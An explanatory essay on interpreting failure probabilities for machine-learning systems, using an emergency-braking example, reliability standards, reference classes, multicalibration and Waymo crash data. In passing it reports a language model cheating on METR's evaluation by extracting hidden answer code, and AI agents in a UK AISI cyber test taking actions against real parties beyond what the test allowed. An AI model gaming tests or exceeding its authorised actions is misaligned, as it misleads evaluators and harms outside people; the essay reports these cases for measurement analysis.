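# What failure probabilities mean for learned systems when deployment differs from testing

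## What does "fails with probability below 10^-6" leave unsaid?

A failure probability is the chance that a system does not do what it should. Engineers write safety requirements as failure probabilities, then show by testing or argument that a product meets them. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) gives an example from civil aviation, where regulators tolerate a failure with minor effects, such as slightly more work for the crew, at a rate of up to 10^-3 per flight hour, or one in a thousand flight hours. In aircraft, such targets have applied to hardware. Pai notes that the committees behind the guidelines for airborne software deliberately left failure probabilities out and require a rigorous development process instead.

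Machine learning complicates that division. A learned system gets its behaviour from training on examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, and its makers expect it to get some inputs wrong. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and other engineers from the aircraft, rail and car industries argue that existing software standards do not fit such systems, because the standards treat software error as purely systematic.

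A car with a learned emergency-braking function films the road with a camera, and a neural network decides whether an obstacle lies in the car's path. If the network finds one, the car brakes. Suppose the only reliability requirement in the specification is that the function "fails with probability below 10^-6", or less than one in a million. Two competent engineers could test the same car against this requirement and reach opposite verdicts, even though the requirement looks precise.

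### The formula behind the figure

Written out, the failure probability is

p = Σₓ P(x) · fail(x)

Here x is a complete description of one situation, including every pixel of the camera image, the car's speed and the state of the road. P(x) is the probability of that situation under the reference distribution, which is the distribution over situations used to compute the failure probability. The term fail(x) is 1 if the car's behaviour in x counts as a failure and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over all situations (or becomes an integral if they vary continuously), so p is the share of the reference distribution on which the function fails. Pai uses this formula for a trained network, and *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) uses it for software in general.

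Suppose the braking network fails in exactly three situations, which occur with probabilities of 5, 2 and 1 in ten million. Then p is 8 × 10^-7 and the car meets its requirement. If a new kind of trailer appears on the roads and makes the most common of these situations twice as common, p rises to 1.3 × 10^-6 and the car no longer meets its requirement, even though the network is unchanged.

The number of faults in a system is therefore also a poor guide to p. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, a tenth as many as removing one fault that causes a failure every five years.

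All the chance in p comes from P, which describes how situations arise. Once the engineers freeze the network's weights (the numbers that training has set), the same input always produces the same output, so, as Pai points out, the network gets a given input right every time or wrong every time. For a fully specified x, fail(x) is therefore either 0 or 1. Zhao distinguishes the assessor's uncertainty about which inputs trigger failures from the uncertainty about which inputs will occur in the future.

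"Fully specified" is a strong condition. "A pedestrian crossing at dusk" covers a vast number of different camera images, and the network may get some right and others wrong, so fail(x) becomes a fraction when x is described this coarsely. The same problem arises with text. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a language model from 2023, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning, so x must include the formatting for that model.

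A language model usually adds randomness of its own. It draws each piece of text at random from a set of weighted candidates, so the same prompt can lead to a good answer one time and a harmful one the next. One way to handle this is to replace fail(x) with q(x), the probability that prompt x leads to a failing answer, which gives p = Σₓ P(x) · q(x). *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead applies the 0-or-1 test to the output rather than the input.

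The failure probability p does not separate the chance that comes from the inputs from the chance that comes from the sampling, and the difference can matter to a user. Suppose p is 0.001. If every prompt fails on one draw in a thousand, asking again after a failure nearly always helps, since two independent draws both fail with probability 10^-6. But p is also 0.001 for a model that fails on every draw for one prompt in a thousand, and then repeating a failed prompt never helps.

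### Seven open points

The braking requirement leaves at least these matters unsettled:

- The failure criterion is the rule that decides whether a given behaviour counts as a failure. Perhaps only a missed obstacle counts; perhaps hard braking for a shadow counts too.
- The unit of exposure is whatever one counts the probability per, and one in a million per camera image is a far weaker promise than one in a million per hour of driving.
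- The reference distribution could be all the driving that the maker's customers do in a year, or it could be the list of scenarios on a test track.
- Somebody has to decide what stays fixed. The figure may cover the one set of weights in the car at release, or every software update over the car's life.
- Probability itself has two common interpretations: a long-run frequency of failures, or an assessor's degree of belief that the next use will fail.
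- Uses may depend on one another. Failures could fall singly and at random, or they could come in runs, as when a low sun dazzles the camera for a whole journey.
- Someone may choose the inputs. Ordinary traffic takes no account of the network's weaknesses, whereas a prankster with a printed pattern looks for them.

A requirement can specify most of this in a few lines. Zhao gives an invented example for a customer-support language model. It specifies the population of customers, the version of the service, the unit (one conversation about a disputed bill), how severe an error must be to count, and the statistical test, which requires the 95% upper bound on the failure probability to be below 2.5%.

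### What counts as a failure

Changing only the failure criterion can change a result substantially. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its attempt to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is the length of task the model completes 50% of the time, measured by how long a human would need rather than how long the model runs. GPT-5.6 Sol's frequent cheating complicated the measurement. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

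METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours, far outside the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Discarding them gave 71 hours, but left several of the informative long tasks without data and widened the interval to between 13 and 11,400 hours. METR considers none of the three figures robust. METR computes time horizons, which are not failure probabilities, from successes and failures, and here changing how those were counted moved the estimate more than twentyfold.

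Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a harm rate, the share of test prompts that draw a harmful answer, depends on the testing as well as the model. It depends on how the testers try to provoke harm, what threat they have in mind, and how they sample and score. For example, a stricter judge who flags borderline answers will get a higher rate from the same answers.

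Li and colleagues use a criterion that changes during the test. They count only failures unlike those already seen, reasoning that a developer can fix or plan for the known ones. Under their rule, a leaked password might count the first time and not the second. The probability they want to bound can therefore only fall as testing goes on, even if the system stays the same. That probability is useful for deciding when to stop looking for new kinds of failure, but it would be a poor measure for the braking function unless the engineers repaired each fault they found.

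For a braking function, the two obvious kinds of failure are missed obstacles and false alarms. Pai analyzes a similar case in aircraft, a network that looks for No Entry signs during taxiing so that the system can warn the crew. The alert can malfunction by sounding without cause or by staying off when it should sound. An earlier safety analysis of the system listed only the needless alert as a malfunction and treated the missing one, wrongly in Pai's view, as a loss of the whole alerting function. Pai's own calculation covers only missed signs, and Pai concedes that leaving out false positives makes the resulting requirements too optimistic.

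Even with an agreed criterion for failure, a person or a system has to apply it, and Zhao distinguishes a failure from the judgement that one occurred. At 10^-6, wrong judgements can far outnumber real failures. If reviewers wrongly flag one good braking decision in 10,000, they will report a failure rate of about 10^-4 for a function whose true p is 10^-6, with roughly a hundred false reports for each real failure.

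### How many tests 10^-6 takes

Suppose the engineers have settled all seven points and want to show by testing that p is below 10^-6. The simplest calculation assumes that the testers draw each situation independently at random from the reference distribution. Each test then fails with probability p regardless of the other results, so n tests all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that gives a clean record at least a 5% chance is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05.

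(1 − p)^n = 0.05, hence n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p, hence p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons for complications they had not yet seen, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a particular complication can rule out only rates above 3% for it, at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the test procedure, not the probability that this particular system is good enough. A system with p at or above the bound would produce such a clean record at most about one time in twenty.

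The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses it to derive the number of failure-free trials needed for several targets: 29 for a failure rate below 0.10, 299 for 0.01 and 2,995 for 0.001. Each tenfold reduction in the target rate requires about ten times as many trials, so the braking function's target of 10^-6 requires about 3 million, all without a failure.

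Public test sets for language models are far smaller than that. Kaur calculates that on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, a model with a harm rate of 0.001 would produce a clean result 0.77 times as often as a model with half that rate, so a clean result does little to distinguish them. If the higher rate is 0.01 instead, 520 prompts are enough to tell the two apart.

A camera that records 30 images a second would produce 3 million in under 28 hours. But neighbouring images show nearly the same scene, and a network that recognises a cyclist in one will very probably recognise the same cyclist in the next. Pai accepts that the images in such a video are not independent. Pai assumes independence to set the requirement, but warns against using that assumption to verify that the network meets it. If images came in groups of 100 that all succeeded or all failed together, the 3 million images would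 amount to 30,000 independent trials, and the bound would be 10^-4 instead of 10^-6.

### Distribution shift

The rule of three bounds p under the reference distribution, which supplied the tests. The car's owner cares about the deployment distribution, the distribution of situations that the system meets in real use. Any difference between the two is called a distribution shift. If Q(x) is the probability of situation x in deployment, the failure rate in use is Σₓ Q(x) · fail(x). If the network is frozen and the failure criterion is fixed, the shift changes only the probabilities that multiply fail(x).

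Suppose the network never brakes when snow is falling, but the maker runs 3 million independent tests in a region without snow and sees no failure. The maker then sells the car in a country where snow is falling in 1% of the situations where the car should brake. If the requirement covers those situations, the failure rate there is at least 0.01, ten thousand times the permitted figure. The statistics were still correct, because p may well be below 10^-6 under the snowless distribution. Another 30 million tests in the same region would tighten that bound without testing the network in snow.

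Engineers have reason to expect some shift. Delseny and colleagues warn that a model will probably perform worse in operation than in testing, because real life is more varied than a dataset. Even if the two match perfectly at release, the match may not last. The chance that Pai's network misses a sign stays constant only while the distribution of its inputs is stable. Li and colleagues extend their method to test tasks drawn from a different distribution than deployment tasks, but the extension is for known shifts, so it would not have covered the snow, which the car's maker did not know about.

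## Is the probability per input, per episode or per hour?

A "situation" in the formula for p could be a single camera image, one encounter with an obstacle or a whole journey, and the same car would have a different p for each. Reliability engineers, who faced this choice long before learned systems existed, usually start by asking whether a system acts only when needed or runs continuously.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

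The emergency shutdown system of a nuclear reactor has to act only when another part of the plant gets into a dangerous condition. Each such occasion is called a demand. For such systems, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) suggests measuring the probability of failure on demand, the share of demands that the system fails to meet. For a system that actively controls a dangerous process, it suggests measuring the rate of failures over time.

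In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood (2000) gives a required failure probability of 10^-3 per demand for the software-based protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, and a possible requirement of 10^-9 per flight hour for aircraft flight control.

The flight-control number is a million times smaller, but that comparison means little without knowing how often the reactor needs its protection system. If the system is needed once a year, 10^-3 per demand means one failure in a thousand years on average, or about 10^-7 per hour. If it is needed once in ten years, the rate is about 10^-8 per hour, only ten times the flight-control figure.

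The international safety standard IEC 61508 uses separate scales for systems that act on demand and systems that run continuously, as Ladkin (2015) explains in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. At its strictest level, a safety function's probability of failure must be below 10^-4 per demand or, if it runs continuously, below 10^-8 per hour. The two limits correspond to the same hourly failure rate only if the function has to act about once every 10,000 hours, or every 14 months.

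In emergency braking, the car can miss an obstacle only when there is one, so a figure per demand suits missed obstacles. But it can brake for a shadow at any moment of a drive, so a figure per hour suits false alarms. If a driver needs the function once in 1,000 hours, a failure probability of 10^-6 per demand means one missed obstacle in a billion hours, whereas 10^-6 false alarms per hour means a thousand needless stops in the same time. An engineer who specified 10^-6 for both would be treating a missed obstacle as a thousand times worse than a false alarm, perhaps without meaning to.

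Even for a system that works continuously, an hour may be the wrong unit. Littlewood and Strigini point out that safety-related failures of flight control are most likely at take-off and landing, so it may be sensible to set the requirement per flight. A long flight has no more take-offs or landings than a short one. Suppose all the risk lies in those two phases and comes to 5 × 10^-9 per flight. On ten-hour routes, the aircraft's failure rate would be 5 × 10^-10 per hour, which meets a limit of 10^-9 per hour. On one-hour routes, the same aircraft's rate would be 5 × 10^-9 per hour, five times the limit.

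### From one frame to an hour of driving

Converting a figure for one use into a figure for many uses takes the same (1 − p)^n that led to the rule of three. If each of n uses fails with probability p, independently of the others, then

P(at least one failure in n uses) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

which is close to n · p as long as n · p is small.

At 30 images, or frames, a second, the car's camera records 108,000 frames an hour. Suppose the car is driving in traffic with a vehicle ahead in every frame, and the network misses that vehicle with a probability of 10^-6 per frame. On average it will miss 0.108 frames an hour, or about one every nine hours. If the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in an hour is

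1 − (1 − 10^-6)^108,000 ≈ 0.10

So a network that fails on one frame in a million has a 10% chance of failing at some point in an hour's drive.

But misses that come from glare or an odd-looking trailer will last longer than a thirtieth of a second. Suppose they always come in runs of 30 frames, or one second, while the rate per frame stays at 10^-6. The network still misses 0.108 frames an hour on average, but in only 0.0036 runs an hour. The chance of any miss in an hour falls from 10% to 0.36%. Someone who drives an hour a day would have an incident every nine months on average, instead of every nine days.

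Whether or not failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n uses lies between p and n · p. For the hour's drive, the range is from one in a million, if all the frames fail or succeed together, to 10.8%. Assuming independence gives a figure near the top of this range, so it is a cautious assumption if the engineers only want to know how often something goes wrong.

Assuming that misses are independent is far from cautious when estimating how often somebody could get hurt. A single missed frame hardly matters when the next one arrives a thirtieth of a second later. Suppose the danger begins only when the network misses the vehicle in ten frames in a row. If each frame has a 10^-6 probability of a miss and misses are independent, ten given frames would all fail with a probability of only 10^-60. If the misses come in runs of 30, every run is long enough to be dangerous.

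| | Independent misses | Misses in runs of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Missed frames per hour, on average | 0.108 | 0.108 |
| Chance of at least one miss in an hour | 10% | 0.36% |
| Dangerous misses (ten or more in a row) per hour | about 10^-55 | 0.0036 |

Both networks meet a requirement of 10^-6 failures per frame, but the one with rarer incidents is the dangerous one. Its 0.0036 incidents per hour is not the rate at which it causes harm, because a collision also requires the vehicle ahead to brake during the second when the network fails to detect it.

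A limit on total downtime does not distinguish a few long outages from many short ones. Littlewood and Strigini mention an American air traffic control system with a limit of about three seconds of total downtime a year. They judge that rare long outages of such a system are probably less dangerous than frequent short ones, so they suggest that it might be better to consider the rate of incidents as well.

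### When uses count as independent

Whether one use affects the next depends partly on what the system carries over. Ladkin gives the example of some protection systems in nuclear plants, where success or failure on one demand does not affect the next. This is because the software returns to the same initial state after each demand and gathers its readings over a period shorter than the gap between demands.

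That condition concerns only the software's memory. Independence also requires unrelated inputs, which neighbouring video frames do not provide.

One remedy is to choose a longer unit. Ladkin describes a client who wants to run a safety function on an existing operating system. The function must fail less than 10^-7 times per hour, and the client has records of about 10^8 hours without a failure. Ladkin doubts that hours of operation behave like independent trials here, and finds it more plausible to treat everything from start-up to shutdown as one trial. (Even that can go wrong. Ladkin passes on the observation that the Linux kernel deliberately leaves part of its memory uncleared at start-up, to seed its random-number generator, so something survives from the previous run.)

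A longer unit makes independence easier to believe, but it also makes the reference distribution harder to describe. If a run is one trial, its input is the complete sequence of events between start-up and shutdown, including their timing, and hardly any such sequence will occur twice. Ladkin concludes that it is close to infeasible to show that future runs will have the same distribution as past ones.

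### Small rates over long exposure

At 10^-9 failures per hour, a single aircraft would average about 114,000 years of flight between failures. Littlewood and Strigini also give a probability of about 0.1 that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has at least one such failure in 30 years. This follows if each aircraft flies about nine hours a day, which gives the fleet a total of 10^8 flight hours.

A one-in-ten chance of catastrophe across the fleet sounds much worse than one failure in 114,000 years, although both come from the same rate of 10^-9 per hour. Littlewood and Strigini use the fleet figure to answer the suspicion that such tiny numbers are meaningless. They do not think it unreasonable to require a fleet-wide probability as low as 0.1, because the system is probably one of many critical systems on the aircraft. With ten such systems, each failing independently at 10^-9 per hour, the chance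 of at least one failure somewhere in the fleet would be 63%.

There are far more cars than airliners. If a million people each drive for an hour a day with a function that fails 10^-6 times per hour, there will be one failure a day on average. The average is the same even if copies of the same network tend to fail together, but the failures would then come in batches.

### Tokens, responses, conversations and tasks

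For a language model, the unit could be a token (the fragment of text that the model produces at each step), a response, a conversation or a task. Suppose one response in a thousand fails and each response has 500 tokens, so the failure rate is two in a million per token. If failures are independent, about 2% of conversations with 20 responses will contain at least one failure, as will about 18% of tasks in which the model works on its own through 200 responses. A seller could truthfully advertise only the per-token rate, even to a buyer who needs the model for such long tasks.

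Tokens are a particularly awkward unit because a model that padded its answers to twice the length would halve its failure rate per token while giving users just as many bad answers.

The independence assumption is also doubtful within a conversation, where a wrong answer becomes part of the next prompt and can lead to further errors.

More fundamentally, whether a task fails depends on more than whether one of its responses fails. A model might give a customer the wrong refund amount and correct it in the next message, which is a failed response in a successful task. Or every response might be accurate and polite while the dispute remains unresolved. Zhao therefore wants the assessor to define where a task begins and ends, what the system resets between tasks, and how to count cases where the customer gives up or the model passes them to a human. The assessor cannot derive these definitions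 from a failure rate per response.

A rate per response does give a rough count of failures for a whole service. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses the formula

expected failures = number of queries × failure rate per response

Broadwater sent each of 90 safety-test prompts to two fairly small models 100 times and had another language model judge the answers. Gemma 3N E4B failed on 19.5% of responses and GPT-OSS-20B on 7.8%. For 100,000 queries, this gives about 19,504 and 7,821 expected failures. Those counts include incoherent text and answers that do not clearly refuse a harmful request. If only harmful answers count as failures, the expected numbers drop to 5,361 and 1,262.

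Broadwater presents the formula as a first approximation that assumes independent responses under fixed conditions. The method leaves out gradual change over time, users who adapt, correlated failures and the memory of AI agents. Correlation between failures doesn't change their expected number, but it does change the spread around that number. With independent responses, the count for GPT-OSS-20B would nearly always fall within about 200 of the expected 7,821. If failures came in batches of 100, the count could easily be off by more than a thousand.

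A difference between the test queries and the deployment queries would cause a larger error in the forecast. Broadwater chose prompts that probe for unsafe behaviour, and the rates apply to a stream of such prompts. If only one query in a thousand were such a prompt and Gemma handled all the others without failure, its expected count would be about 20 failures per 100,000 queries rather than 19,504.

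### Counting runs or actions

The unit also matters for AI agents, which work through many steps on their own. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, disclosed that some agents had acted against real people and organisations during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' classifiers, which block dangerous cyber activity. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the test comprised 122 runs with seven models, and 10 of those runs contained a total of 19 actions that went beyond what the test allowed.

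The rate is 8% when counted by run and 0.16 actions per run when counted by action, which is nearly twice as high. The rate per run is more useful for estimating how often a test will need an intervention, and the number of actions is more useful for tracing the consequences.

Both figures are averages over very different models. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. It had 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of them were affected. Its rates were therefore 21% of runs affected and 0.40 actions per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions, both in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

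The actions were also clustered. If the 17 actions had been spread independently across the 43 runs, they would have affected about 14 runs on average, but they affected only nine. AISI cautions that the 19 cases were not separate incidents, since they arose mainly from one sustained line of activity by a single agent. The runs were not fully independent either, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left online. A confidence interval that treated the 122 runs as independent trials would therefore be too narrow. It would also apply only to this test, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other contexts.

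A rate per run also depends on where the run starts. Anthropic later replayed one of the Mythos 5 runs from a particular point in the transcript. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the model began the most serious of the unsanctioned actions in 83% of the replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. That figure is compatible with the 21%, which covers any unsanctioned action in runs that started from the beginning, because the 83% applies only to runs that have reached the point where the replays began.

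## Which population of cases is the probability about?

Even after choosing one drive as the unit of exposure, we still have to decide which drives to count. A drive home on a wet night along an unlit country road belongs to the set of all drives that the car's owners make. It also belongs to the smaller sets of their night drives, their drives in rain, and their few wet-night drives on that road. The braking function may fail at a different rate in each set. Philosophers call the problem of choosing between these rates the reference class problem. A reference class is the set of cases used to assign a probability to a single case.

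### Rules for choosing a class

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance* (second edition, 1876). He considered the probability that John Smith, an Englishman of fifty with consumption, will live to sixty-one. Smith belongs to two groups that survive at different rates, Englishmen of fifty and people with consumption.

The best-known rule, which Hans Reichenbach proposed in *The Theory of Probability* (1949), is to use the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. If the carmaker has good figures for night drives but hardly any for wet nights, the rule selects night drives. But if the carmaker also has good figures for drives in rain, the rule doesn't determine which class to use, because neither contains the other. The rule also doesn't define "reliable", so engineers can change the class by changing how much data they require.

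A narrower class isn't always better either. Restricting the figures to drives on Tuesdays in red cars only throws data away, since the colour and the weekday presumably make no difference. Reichenbach's student Wesley Salmon therefore proposed using the broadest homogeneous class. A class is homogeneous if no further selection within it changes the probability of the outcome (Roth and Tolbert, 2025, *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*).

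For a frozen network, that rule gives a correct but useless answer. Any class that contains both failures and successes can be divided further, so the broadest homogeneous classes are the inputs on which the network fails and the inputs on which it doesn't. Their failure rates are 1 and 0, and we can't place tonight's drive in the right class without already knowing whether the network will fail. We could instead use a class that nobody knows how to divide further, but then the probability would depend on how thoroughly people have searched for ways to divide it.

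Henry Kyburg used ranges rather than single frequencies. Suppose the failure rate per million drives is between 1 and 2 for all drives, between 3 and 5 at night and between 6 and 9 in rain. Two ranges conflict if neither lies inside the other. When ranges conflicted, Kyburg preferred statistics from a full joint distribution to statistics that leave a variable out, and statistics for a class to statistics for any broader class that contains it. The second preference rules out the range for all drives. The ranges for night and rain still conflict, so the failure probability for a drive on a rainy night is the smallest range that covers both, 3 to 9 per million.

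The real rate on wet nights could be 50 per million if darkness and spray together cause the camera to fail. Testing on a few wet nights would not correct the answer. After 3,000 such drives without a failure, the rule of three gives a range from 0 to 1,000 per million. That range contains both ranges from the broader classes, so it conflicts with neither, and Kyburg's rules then favour those two because they are more precise.

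Lawyers face the same choice when they use statistics about a group as evidence about one person. Edward Cheng proposed in 2009 that they treat it as a problem of statistical model selection. A blog post from the University of Kent describes the main technique, Akaike's Information Criterion, as a way to choose between classes consistently. The criterion favors splitting a class only if two separate rates improve the fit to the data enough to justify the extra parameter. This is awkward for very reliable systems, because a single rate of zero perfectly fits a test record with no failures. The criterion then rules out every split and leaves the class of all drives.

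### Hájek's argument

All these rules look for the right frequency, and one might hope to avoid the problem by interpreting probability in some other way. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the other interpretations have versions of the same problem:

- The classical interpretation counts equally possible cases, and the answer depends on which cases one lists as equal.
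- On the logical interpretation, a probability measures how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, so it changes with the evidence one includes.
- A propensity is the tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. "This car at night" and "this car at night in rain" are different set-ups.
- Degrees of belief need something to constrain them. If known frequencies do that, the assessor has to choose which frequencies.

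Radical subjectivism needs no reference class, because it accepts any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another. But then, given the same test records, one assessor could put the failure probability at 10^-6 and another at one half, and neither would be mistaken. Hájek calls such accounts "no-theory" theories, because they leave unclear why probability should guide decisions.

Hájek thinks there is no such thing as *the* probability that the car misses an obstacle tonight, because probability always relates an outcome to a condition. Textbooks usually start from unconditional probabilities and define conditional probability as a ratio, P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B). Hájek instead takes P(A | B) as basic. The probability of a miss can then be 4 in a million given night and 7 in a million given rain without contradiction.

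The other question is which of these probabilities should guide a person who has to act, and Hájek concedes that it remains open. This matters less to someone writing a requirement, who can stipulate a reference distribution, than to the driver about to set out in the rain.

The driver could condition on everything known about the drive, but that would probably leave a class with one member and no record of failures. The probability would then have to come from a model or a prior opinion, and assessors can differ about those. *The propensity theory* (2007) claims to solve the problem by restating propensities in terms of Judea Pearl's theory of causation. For a frozen network, however, the causes of a miss include the individual pixels, so a complete causal description brings the probability back to 0 or 1. *Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) builds on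 Hájek and rejects the view that treating probabilities as degrees of belief is enough. It identifies the real problem as which objective considerations should constrain those beliefs. That seems right for the braking function, where the engineers disagree about which test results are relevant to tonight's drive.

### Between one input and all driving

Engineers can look for a class somewhere between the exact input, where the rate is 0 or 1, and all driving, where the average can hide a dangerous group. If group g makes up a share w_g of all demands and fails at rate p_g, the overall rate is

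p = Σ w_g · p_g

Suppose one demand in 2,000 involves a flatbed trailer on an unlit wet road, and the network misses one such trailer in 1,000. Everywhere else it misses one obstacle in two million. The overall rate is then

0.0005 × 10^-3 + 0.9995 × (5 × 10^-7) ≈ 10^-6

The average is just below one in a million, so the car meets its requirement. Yet half of all the failures come from a kind of demand that makes up only one in 2,000. For a night worker at a haulage depot who meets only demands of this kind, the car fails 2,000 times as often as it does for drivers who never meet them.

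The overall failure rate p does limit each group's rate, which can be at most p / w_g, where w_g is the group's share of all demands. If p is 10^-6, a group with a tenth of all demands fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The group with the trailers could fail as often as once in 500, and a group that makes up one demand in a million could fail every time.

To show with 95% confidence that the trailer group's failure rate is below 10^-3, the engineers need about 3,000 demands from it without a failure. They would have to sample 6 million demands at random to get that many, and 6 billion to show a rate below 10^-6 for the group. Staging trailer encounters takes far fewer demands, but the engineers must already suspect that trailers are a problem. They also can't test every combination of conditions thoroughly, because twenty yes-or-no features, such as rain or street lighting, define more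 than a million combinations. Three million tests would leave about three for each combination, and three successes only show, at the same confidence, that its failure rate is below 63%.

### Accuracy on many groups at once

Multicalibration offers a partial way out. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced it in 2018 in research on algorithmic fairness, and Roth and Tolbert explain it in terms of reference classes. Suppose the carmaker replaces the single failure rate with a forecaster, a second model that gives each situation its own failure probability. The maker also lists the groups that matter, such as night, rain and country roads. The forecaster is multicalibrated if, for every group S on the list,

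|average forecast in S − actual failure rate in S| ≤ ε

where ε is a small tolerance. The groups may overlap. Instead of choosing between the night figure and the rain figure, the maker requires the forecaster to be right about both on average.

To build such a forecaster, developers look for a listed group whose average forecast is off by more than ε, use data from that group to correct its members' forecasts, and repeat. A correction can make another group's average forecast less accurate, but each one lowers the overall squared error by an amount proportional to ε² times the corrected group's share of cases. Since squared error cannot fall below zero, the process has to stop. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of groups, but it also grows as the rarest group gets rarer.

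Being right about night and about rain does not guarantee being right about wet nights. In this invented record of 100 million demands, the forecasts are exactly right for day, night, dry weather and rain:

| | Demands (millions) | Actual failures | Forecast failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70 | 10 | 1 |
| Dry night | 20 | 4 | 13 |
| Wet day | 9 | 6 | 15 |
| Wet night | 1 | 10 | 1 |

On wet nights the forecast is one failure per million demands, but the actual rate is ten per million. The developers could have caught this error by listing wet nights as a separate group. They could also have listed "all situations with a forecast of one in a million", since the definition allows groups that depend on the forecasts. The forecasts can still be wrong in this way for any group that nobody lists.

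Two forecasters with different errors can help find missing groups. Roth and Tolbert describe a procedure, developed with Weinstein, that collects the cases where one forecaster's figure exceeds the other's by more than ε. The forecasters' average figures over those cases also differ by more than ε, so at least one average is off by more than ε/2, and data from those cases show which. The procedure corrects that forecaster and repeats until the two nearly agree on nearly all cases. Roth and Tolbert conclude that large numbers of predictions make the reference class problem more manageable, although the single-case problem remains.

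The worked example has a tolerance, ε, of 0.05 and needs at most about 34,000 cases. That is reasonable for predicting which patients will return to hospital, but at this tolerance a forecaster that predicted no failures would count as accurate for any group that fails less than 5% of the time. For the braking function, ε would have to be around 10^-6. The data requirement grows as √E · ln(1/δ) / ε^3.5, where E is the initial squared error and δ is the chance that the procedure goes wrong. With E as low as 10^-6 and δ at 5%, this comes to about 3 × 10^18 cases. Fewer may be enough, but this figure suggests that multicalibration suits common errors far better than very rare ones.

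### Waymo and human drivers

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, publishes regular comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers. Waymo's *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, against 3.77 for the human benchmark, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the rates are 0.01 and 0.21, a reduction of 95%. The injury figures by city are:

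| | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta area | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Human drivers' rates vary much more between cities than Waymo's do. The reduction is largest in San Francisco, even though Waymo's rate is lower in Phoenix and Austin. Measured against the Los Angeles benchmark, the San Francisco reduction would be 73% instead of 90%.

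The benchmark comes from police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven, for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo then adjusts it to match where its cars drive. If a share w of Waymo's miles falls in an area where humans crash at rate r, that area contributes w · r to the benchmark. Suppose humans have 8 crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs, and do a tenth of their driving in the centre. Their average is 2.6. If Waymo drives 60% of its miles in the centre, the adjusted benchmark is 5.6. A Waymo rate of 1.4 would be 46% below the human average and 75% below the adjusted benchmark. The adjusted comparison is fairer because it compares Waymo with humans driving in the same areas. It does not account for time of day, since the human mileage data are annual averages, even though crash rates tend to be higher late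 at night.

Waymo also adjusts the human injury rate upward to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 and the reduction 74%. Waymo concedes that a national estimate of underreporting may not fit the cities where it operates.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, compared driverless cars with human drivers on a different class of crashes. It counted only crashes serious enough to be reportable to the police, because driverless operators must report even minor contact to the federal government, while human drivers often leave small collisions unreported. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, Waymo had 64 such crashes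 in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo's own comparison shows its largest reduction in injury crashes.

The two San Francisco figures cover different periods as well as different crashes. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the 35% may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable to the police. If people there report fewer minor crashes than elsewhere, the recorded human rate is too low, and so the calculated reduction for Waymo is too small. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but Waymo drove only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag. At the study's average human rate, one would expect two crashes over that distance.

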